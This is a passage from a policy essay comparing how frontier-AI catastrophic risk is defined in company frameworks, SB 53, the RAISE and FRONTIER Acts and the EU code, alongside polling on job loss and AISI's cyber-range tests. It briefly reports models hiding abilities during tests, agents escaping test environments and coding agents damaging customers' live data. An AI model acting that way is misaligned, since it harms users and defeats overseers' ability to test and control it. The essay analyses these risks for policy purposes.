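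OpenAI's policy has the most explicit rules for choosing categories. A harm must pass five tests. There must be a plausible way for a frontier model to cause it, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021. Finally, it must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy.

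Job displacement could pass OpenAI's severity test. If ten million workers each lost $20,000, the total would be $200 billion. OpenAI's criteria probably still exclude it, mainly because job losses build up over months or years and governments can replace at least some of the lost income.

The first edition of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion as well as cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. In 2024 OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o could change people's political opinions and rated it slightly above the line between low and medium risk. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that the risks did not fit its new criteria and that many of them needed solutions across society. It continued to prohibit political manipulation in its usage rules and to investigate influence campaigns by its users.

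Those rules still restrict what customers may do, but OpenAI no longer has to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that scores high on persuasion, though it still must for one that scores high on hacking. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagree about what a safety framework is for.

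In 2025, OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", along with several behaviours linked to loss of control, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests. The company studies these but has not set full thresholds for them. It was still using the framework's Critical level when it rated Astra in September 2026.

### What the companies asked Congress to cover

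In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published lists of risks they wanted federal law to address. Anthropic listed biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those worse. It chose risks it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change as understanding improves.

One could argue that job displacement meets those three conditions too. A worker who loses a career at fifty may never recover the lost earnings, and many economists consider at least some displacement plausible within a few years. Displacement is not on Anthropic's list because the company defines a catastrophe as death, injury or damage, a definition it took from existing state law.

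OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models for cyber and CBRN threats, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI). Once the federal government had the scientific staff and skills, these models would have to go through the centre's evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks, but states could still experiment in areas such as youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education. The paper does not include employment among the risks to test for or its examples of areas to leave to the states.

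In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan depends on measurements and definitions that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even cyber and CBRN capability. OpenAI proposes that the centre develop the methods later, with the companies it will evaluate. The institute also pointed out that the rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. It warned that such gaps can last, noting that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

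### The definition in American law

SB 53 avoids part of this problem by putting numbers in its definition. A catastrophic risk under the law has these elements.

- The risk is "foreseeable and material", and it comes from a developer building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model.
- The model would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Property can be tangible or intangible.
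- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things. It could give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful activity by the federal government. The last exclusion removes most American military use of AI from the definition.

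New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same numbers and causes as California's law. The legislature first passed a version with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final text in March 2026, bringing key definitions into line with California's. Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 involved no new finding about what AI can do, but it made the two states' rules easier to follow together.

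The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also excludes a fall in the value of shares from damage to property. Without that rule, an accident that cut a developer's own market value by more than $1 billion might have met the law's threshold for harm even if no one else was harmed. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to follow a published safety framework.

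Federal bills have followed the states' definition of catastrophic risk. A draft called the Great American AI Act largely matched it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and also excludes falls in share value. But it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the listed causes, and it replaces California's requirement that assistance be expert-level with a requirement that it not be publicly available.

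The FRONTIER Act also sets a standard for acceptable risk. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. Only harms that fit the bill's definition of catastrophic risk count against the model, but the definition does not limit which benefits count in its favor. An evaluator could therefore count employers' savings on wages as a benefit without counting workers' lost wages as a harm. The bill's sponsors may not have intended this, and regulators could correct it when they write the detailed rules.

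In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require reports of smaller events as well, though it would let the government act only on much larger ones. Unless another part of the definition applies, California counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, on the web forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm, so a model that broke out of a test environment would probably have to be reported within 72 hours.

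### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, uses the same numbers as California's law. California uses them to determine which risks a company must assess and report, and the draft also uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. The three reported causes leave out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although California's law covers them. They also leave out automated research, the fourth risk on the list that Anthropic published in June.

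Safety campaigners were angry about the draft for other reasons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft let independent evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examined, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, the legal expert who had called the draft "pretty reasonable", warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had called this danger "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested licensing evaluators or assigning them at random.

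Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the section on overriding state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he proposed risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds that it must meet before going further. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. These proposals would move checks earlier and put much more weight on automated research, but the categories would still concern dangerous capabilities.

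No publicly disclosed AI incident has come near the legal threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion in the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reached a similar conclusion about a group of cases that included agents escaping test environments and coding agents damaging customers' live data. Both findings depend on what companies and victims choose to reveal. The laws are also meant to prevent events that have not yet happened, so they could be useful even if no incident has ever met the threshold. But the threshold rests on judgement about future models, because nobody has yet had to apply it to a real disaster.

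### The European list

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has no threshold in deaths or dollars. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four specified systemic risks in their most capable models:

- CBRN risks, which include making such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive;
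- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure; and
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

European rules differ from American law mainly in covering harmful manipulation. If a model helped a foreign government deceive millions of voters, but caused no deaths or property loss and involved no CBRN weapon, cyberattack or escape from control, the event would fall outside California's SB 53. In Europe, manipulation is one of the risks that developers must assess before they put a model on the market. A legislature can thus treat a harm as grave without specifying a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss.

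Developers that sign the code also agree to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company could identify mass unemployment as a risk to society, but it would have to make that case itself, whereas the four specified risks apply to every signatory automatically.

| Rule | Size of harm | Causes or risks listed |
|---|---|---|
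| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | CBRN assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; escape from control |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, excluding falls in share value | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same, excluding falls in share value | The same, plus help with cyber weapons |
| Anthropic's draft bill (power to block) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage; danger must be imminent | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from control |
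| EU code of practice | No number | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

### A $1.1 billion attack and a $2 billion loss

If an AI agent acting without supervision broke into a hospital company's network and destroyed $1.1 billion worth of data and equipment, that would be a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A foreseeable risk of such an attack meets the American definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, even if no patient is hurt.

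In the second case, several hundred employers buy AI software over two years and lay off 100,000 workers. Each worker loses $20,000 in pay before finding another job. The total loss is $2 billion, nearly twice the cost of the attack, but this risk does not count because the losses come from many separate decisions by employers, and replacing staff with software is not one of the listed causes. A court would probably also not treat future wages as property.

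If a single employer dismissed all 100,000 people on the same morning, a court might agree that this was one incident, but the law still wouldn't cover it because it would have none of the listed causes. For the same reason, changing the $1 billion figure would not bring job displacement under the law.

California's wording covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover the hospital attack if human criminals had directed it themselves and used the model only as an adviser. The FRONTIER Act might still cover that attack under its clause on cyber weapons. Some accidents would probably fall outside both. Suppose an AI system controlling a power grid made a mistake under its operators' supervision and 60 people died in the blackout. Neither law would be likely to apply, because the accident would involve no weapon or crime and the system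 would not have escaped its operators' control. The Center for AI Policy feared a similar gap when Britain renamed its institute.

### The case for a narrow list

Covering cyberattacks but not job losses has practical advantages. Investigators may be able to trace a cyberattack to a particular model through records of the model's activity, and then ask whether its developer took proper care. They could rarely do this for a lost job, because the employer may have cut staff due to AI, higher interest rates or weak sales, and may have used software from several developers. Developers can also test a model for hacking ability before release and hold it back if the results are bad, whereas job losses depend on how employers later use the model.

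Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, gives a broader defence in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants governments to concentrate on abilities that were previously impossible or limited to a few well-funded groups, such as designing a new pathogen. He argues that existing law, with modest changes, can mostly handle harms that AI only makes more common, including discrimination and misleading images. He adds that broad rules cost small firms more than large ones, which can afford compliance departments, and that security measures attract support from both American parties.

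Frazier's argument works best where a law already covers the harm. A person discriminated against by an AI hiring system can use the same statutes as someone discriminated against by a manager, but a worker whose job disappears has little beyond layoff notice and unemployment insurance. Frazier does not discuss job loss, though he includes productivity tools and business analytics in what he calls "boring AI", which he thinks needs no special rules. These are among the products most likely to replace office work.

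The line between new and familiar harms is also uncertain. Frazier accepts that people may disagree about whether AI creates a new kind of privacy harm when it infers an illness or a pregnancy from data that a person never thought of as medical. Job loss is similarly hard to classify. Machines have displaced workers for centuries, which suggests a familiar problem, but a technology that affected many occupations at once and left displaced workers with few others to move into might create a new one.

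### The objection that tests set priorities

Critics can argue that under this approach, the harms that count are the ones companies can test for. Once a danger has a test, developers hire people to run it and publish the scores, and legislators then have figures to put into law. A harm without a test can look less serious even if it affects more people. The spread of a single definition from California to New York and then to several federal bills gives this argument some support. Later drafters had good reasons to reuse wording that companies already followed, but each time they also left out the same harms.

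Whether a harm can be tested explains only part of the list. OpenAI had a working test for persuasion and dropped the category anyway. Recursive self-improvement and loss of control are on the companies' lists even though, as the Institute for Security and Technology complained, nobody has agreed how to measure them. GDPval is a working test too, but no company has attached a threshold to it. The listed harms are mostly ones that could be sudden and very large, and that a developer could address by changing or withholding a model.

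These features are good reasons to give developers special duties, but weaker reasons to think other harms are small, and the laws do not claim that they are. New York's act leaves duties under other laws in place, so the state can still tax automation or pay for retraining. The narrow list becomes a problem if legislators treat it as a complete list of the harms AI might cause and leave the others to departments without new money or powers.

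The list may also be hard to change. Beginning in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions every year, considering which models and developers the law should cover as the technology advances. The required review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding another kind of harm would depend on the legislature acting on its own.

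## Where jobs and inequality sit in policy and public opinion

A narrow list of catastrophic risks would matter less if other officials had the money and powers to deal with job loss. In the United States and Britain, those officials mostly pay for training and collect statistics. The leading AI companies study how people use their models at work and suggest policies, but no finding from that research can delay a model's release. In polls, the public takes both catastrophic risks and job loss seriously, though how people rank them depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

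### What governments do for displaced workers

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, promised a "worker-first AI agenda" and gave much of that work to the Department of Labor. The department would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to track AI's effects on jobs and plan for different scenarios. It would also use available discretionary money to quickly retrain people who lose work to AI, and advise states on using existing federal funds to train workers before layoffs happen. The Treasury would explain when employers can offer AI training as a tax-free benefit. The plan created no new payment for people who lose their jobs.

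In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican who had already co-sponsored the bill on compulsory model testing, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act to get better information about AI's effect on jobs. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and which vacancies they had left unfilled. The department would publish the totals.

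New York has already tried a simpler version of the Hawley–Warner bill's reporting requirement. Since March 2025, the state's form for mass-layoff notices has asked employers whether automation contributed to the cuts. Almost a year later, Bloomberg reported that no company had ticked the box. Perhaps AI had caused none of those layoffs, but employers also have little reason to volunteer an answer that could anger staff and customers. The bill would face the same difficulty because it also relies on companies' own accounts of why they cut jobs.

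California has gone further than the federal plan, which does not bind employers. In September 2026 the state banned employers from firing people on the decision of an AI system alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill on the same subject, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025 because he thought it too broad. The ban regulates only how companies make the decision, so a company can still replace its bookkeepers with software if a manager reviews and signs the dismissals.

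Britain set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor the labour market and advise ministers. The technology secretary, whose department also contains the AI Security Institute, announced it together with a target of giving 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030. Jobs and security are therefore not in wholly separate parts of the British government, but they still involve different tools. The institute can examine a model before its release, while the unit studies what happens in workplaces.

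Labour agencies don't always have less money than the bodies that test AI, but they lack money set aside for AI and any power over the models. For the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress gave states about $1.1 billion to help laid-off workers and let NIST spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute. But the larger sum has to cover layoffs from every cause. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, so it comes to about $55 per person, while the institute could concentrate on a handful of developers. The comparison also leaves out the NSA, whose budget is secret.

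### What the companies study and propose

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. Its researchers sort anonymised conversations with Claude, the company's model, by occupational task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with Claude. A related programme, Economic Futures, funds outside research and brings economists and officials together. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas for different levels of disruption. Training grants would make sense in almost any case, while a tax on AI use or a national fund holding shares in AI companies might suit severe disruption.

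OpenAI built GDPval and has planned a jobs platform, along with certificates in AI skills for 10 million Americans by 2030. In April 2026 it suggested testing a four-day week and creating a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of AI's profits.

These programmes produce useful information that few outsiders could get, since only the companies can see what their customers do with the models. But each company sees only its own customers and cannot tell from a conversation whether anyone later lost a job. It also has a commercial interest in how the results look.

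The research has no formal connection to decisions about releasing models. If Anthropic found that its next model could do most of a bookkeeper's work, it could publish the result and recommend a tax, but nothing in its Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to delay the release.

### Amodei's five risks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats economic disruption as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, considers what could go wrong with "powerful AI", by which he means systems that outperform Nobel prizewinners in most relevant fields and can work independently for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, which he compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks what a national security adviser should fear if such a country appeared, and names five kinds of risk:

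- AI systems acting against human wishes;
- people using AI to cause mass destruction;
- people or states using AI to seize power;
- economic disruption, including job loss and concentrated wealth; and
- indirect effects of very rapid change.

Job loss is therefore on a security official's list, which is unusual. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also worries about personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would buy. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

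Amodei's remedies for job loss are gentler than those for weapons. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and he accepts that they make some models noticeably more expensive to run. For jobs, he hopes to steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer people, though Fortune (2026) quotes his admission that "any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both". He wants employers to find new roles for staff whose work AI takes over, and thinks that in a much richer world companies might keep paying people who no longer produce economic value. He also supports government action, but the essay does not propose holding back a model because of its effect on employment.

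Amodei sounded more hopeful about jobs in May. According to Fortune (2026), he cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase demand for it. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. He also cited Amdahl's law from computer science, which holds that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. Likewise, a person who does the tenth of a job that AI cannot do may become more valuable. Neither idea guarantees that new work will arrive in time for people who lose their jobs, and Amodei has warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

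### What Americans say they fear

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Majorities of both parties agreed on each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Only about half gave such importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The leader of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, had emphasised the danger of not being first.

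Other polls also find wide concern about jobs and about safety, but they cannot show which is greater.

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults by phone in mid-March 2026, and 70% thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up 14 percentage points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Only 7% expected AI to create more opportunities. Quinnipiac surveyed another 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. In March Quinnipiac asked what people expected, but in September it asked whether they were concerned about something that might never happen, so the two figures don't show that more people fear extinction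 than job loss.

Americans also expect AI's gains to be unequal. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, respondents thought low-paid workers were at risk and that high earners and technology companies would benefit, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*.

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranks AI alongside dangers unrelated to technology, by the share of people who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each. NORC surveyed 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April 2026. Corrupt officials came first at 61.1% and another world war second at 58%, as the Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports. AI harming the political process was third at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy seventh at 49.7%. AI replacing people at work ranked lower but still in the top 25,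 according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

The survey's margin of error is 3.79 percentage points, so the items ranked third to tenth are practically tied, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* points out. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) already included AI replacing people in the workforce, although the magazine reports that Chapman first asked about AI in 2026. That prospect frightened 49.2% of respondents in 2025, compared with 52.3% for biological warfare and 44.6% for being unemployed. AI's arrival in the top ten may therefore reflect new questions about politics and the economy as much as any rise in fear.

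"Hurting the economy" is also vague. One person might be thinking of mass unemployment and another of a stock-market crash, so its seventh place in Chapman's ranking does not measure fear about jobs specifically.

### Why rating and choosing give different results

The AP-NORC poll let people rate every goal as very important, so the ratings could hide which goals they would put first. Suppose ten people give the highest rating to both human control and protecting workers. The two goals would tie, even if seven of the ten would choose protecting workers when made to pick one. A forced choice alone, however, would not show that all ten cared about both.

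In the CBS News (2026) exit poll for the midterm elections, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When asked to choose the single most important issue, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is weak evidence that voters fear for their jobs or fear rogue AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility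 bills.

Forced-choice questions have their own weakness, because the pollster chooses the options. CNN's exit poll asked voters for their top issue, and *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), from the conservative site The Blaze, published the early figures. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll that asked for people's biggest concern about AI and electricity. Rowland's *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reports on an April 2025 Center Square poll that offered 2,527 registered voters several options, each combining a prediction with a policy. The table also includes a question from Quinnipiac's September poll.

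| Poll | Choices and share choosing each |
|---|---|
| CNN exit poll, November 2026 | Economy 39%; democracy 32%; immigration 14%; health care 8%; foreign policy 4%; crime 3% |
| Politico | Higher electricity costs 29%; blackouts 24%; job loss 21% |
| Center Square, April 2025 | AI threatens humanity, so regulate it 33%; AI will eliminate many jobs but is no threat to humanity, so regulate it 31%; don't regulate AI, but help people who lose jobs 13%; don't regulate AI, and existing unemployment programmes are enough 7%; unsure 14% |
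| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | People using AI to harm humanity 52%; autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33% |

CNN's figures add up to 100%, which suggests that AI was not an option. Voters who feared losing work to AI would probably have chosen the economy, as would voters angry about grocery prices. Quinnipiac offered two security dangers and no economic one. Center Square's respondents could not say that AI threatened both jobs and humanity, although many Americans apparently believe this, so the near tie between the poll's two most popular answers is weak evidence of how many people hold either fear.

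The wording of a question can also suggest a danger to respondents. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress had pollsters ask 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users", and 63% said yes (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). Just as many might have said yes if the example had been mass layoffs.

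In these polls, large majorities want the government to act on both AI safety and jobs, but no poll shows that the public would put either one first.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of AI companies have long complained that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms already happening. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial. If the argument is right, the security framing could weaken public concern about jobs even if nobody intends that.

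Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

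The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, including biased decisions and job loss. In every group, participants remained more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

A later, non-experimental survey fits this result. CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). For many people, the two fears seem to be part of a general distrust of the technology.

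The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, because the researchers assigned headlines at random and used large samples. But reading a few headlines is not the same as seeing years of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could become more concerned about one without becoming less concerned about another.

Legislators do face that trade-off, since a committee that spends a month drafting rules on cyberattacks cannot spend that month on unemployment insurance, even if all its members care about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study committees, so their results cannot show how Congress divides its time. The security bills of 2026 are not conclusive either, because labour bills may have stalled over employer opposition, party disagreements about welfare, or a lack of agreement among economists on how many jobs AI was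 eliminating. A better test would track the hearings, staff and spending devoted to AI's effects on work before and after a surge of alarm about catastrophe.

### Politicians who combine the two

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has campaigned on both kinds of risk. In October 2025 he released a report on AI and job loss that called for a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. By September 2026 he was proposing a ban on superintelligence. In a later speech he called AI "a national emergency" and spoke of its dangers to jobs, health and humanity's future. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January.

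In securitization theory's terms, Sanders is making a securitizing move that includes workers. Under his bill, companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity. The government could break up companies that violated the law, and executives could go to prison for decades.

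Sanders has also called for a national ban on data centres, citing their defeats in local votes. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related facilities. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the 40 were in Ohio and that many only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato opposes a national ban, but its point about the count is fair. The results show strong local resistance to these facilities but are poor evidence that voters want to stop AI research.

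Talking about jobs and survival in the same speech may bring together voters who care about different things, but it is harder to address both in one law. Sanders's ban would cover systems based on how capable or dangerous they were. Software well short of human ability in most functions could still replace bookkeepers, and the ban would not stop companies from using it that way once its developer met the department's safety requirements. Those workers would still depend on measures such as his proposed tax.

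## How AI adds to cyberattacks, and what has been measured

Cyberattack is the frontier AI risk with the most public evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Since 2025, criminals and state hackers have used AI to break into real organisations, and AI developers' own agents have also broken into them. By December 2026, the best models could take over a well-protected simulated network without human help. The known damage from real attacks includes stolen personal data and government services forced offline for days. This is serious but far short of the catastrophes that recent laws describe.

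### How an attack proceeds

An attack on an organisation usually has five stages.

1. The attackers choose a target and map the computers and services it exposes to the internet.
2. They get in by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee.
3. They move from the first machine to others, collecting passwords and permissions on the way.
4. They reach what they came for, such as a customer database or control of the whole network.
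5. They steal, encrypt or destroy data, and criminals then have to turn the result into money.

AI saves the most time in the first four stages, which involve a lot of searching and failed attempts. A human hacker can work on only a few targets at once, while software agents can work on hundreds. AI probably helps less with the end of the fifth stage, because laundering a ransom still requires accomplices and bank or cryptocurrency accounts.

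So far, AI's contribution to cyberattacks has been speed and scale. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to many intrusions in which attackers used AI agents. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the attackers use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as before, but they reach more organisations and try more ways in. AI can also help people with little skill carry out attacks when they could not have completed every stage themselves.

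### How long a task can a model complete?

AISI's longest-running measurement uses small, self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

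In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 AISI had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

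The 4.7-month figure does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that runs similar tests on general software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

This method can barely measure the best models now, because the tasks are too easy for them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that cap, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The doubling times are therefore good evidence of rapid improvement up to early 2026, but they cannot show how long a task the newest models can handle.

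### Tests on simulated networks

A real attack requires many steps in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

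A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment that the first version had failed to complete. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two tests, so a government that tests a model only once, before release, may underestimate later versions.

Both ranges were easy targets in important ways, because AISI gave the models network access at the start, no defenders were watching, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

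The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the security design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its three separate sections have strong login controls and automatic protection against malicious software. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started without any login details and had to take administrative control of the research section.

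AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
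| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run on AISI's hardened cyber range took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses about unfamiliar systems and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

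In some respects, the result still overstates what an outside attacker could do. A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal services from the beginning, so they did not have to break in from outside. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and no human or AI team responded to the attack. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations.

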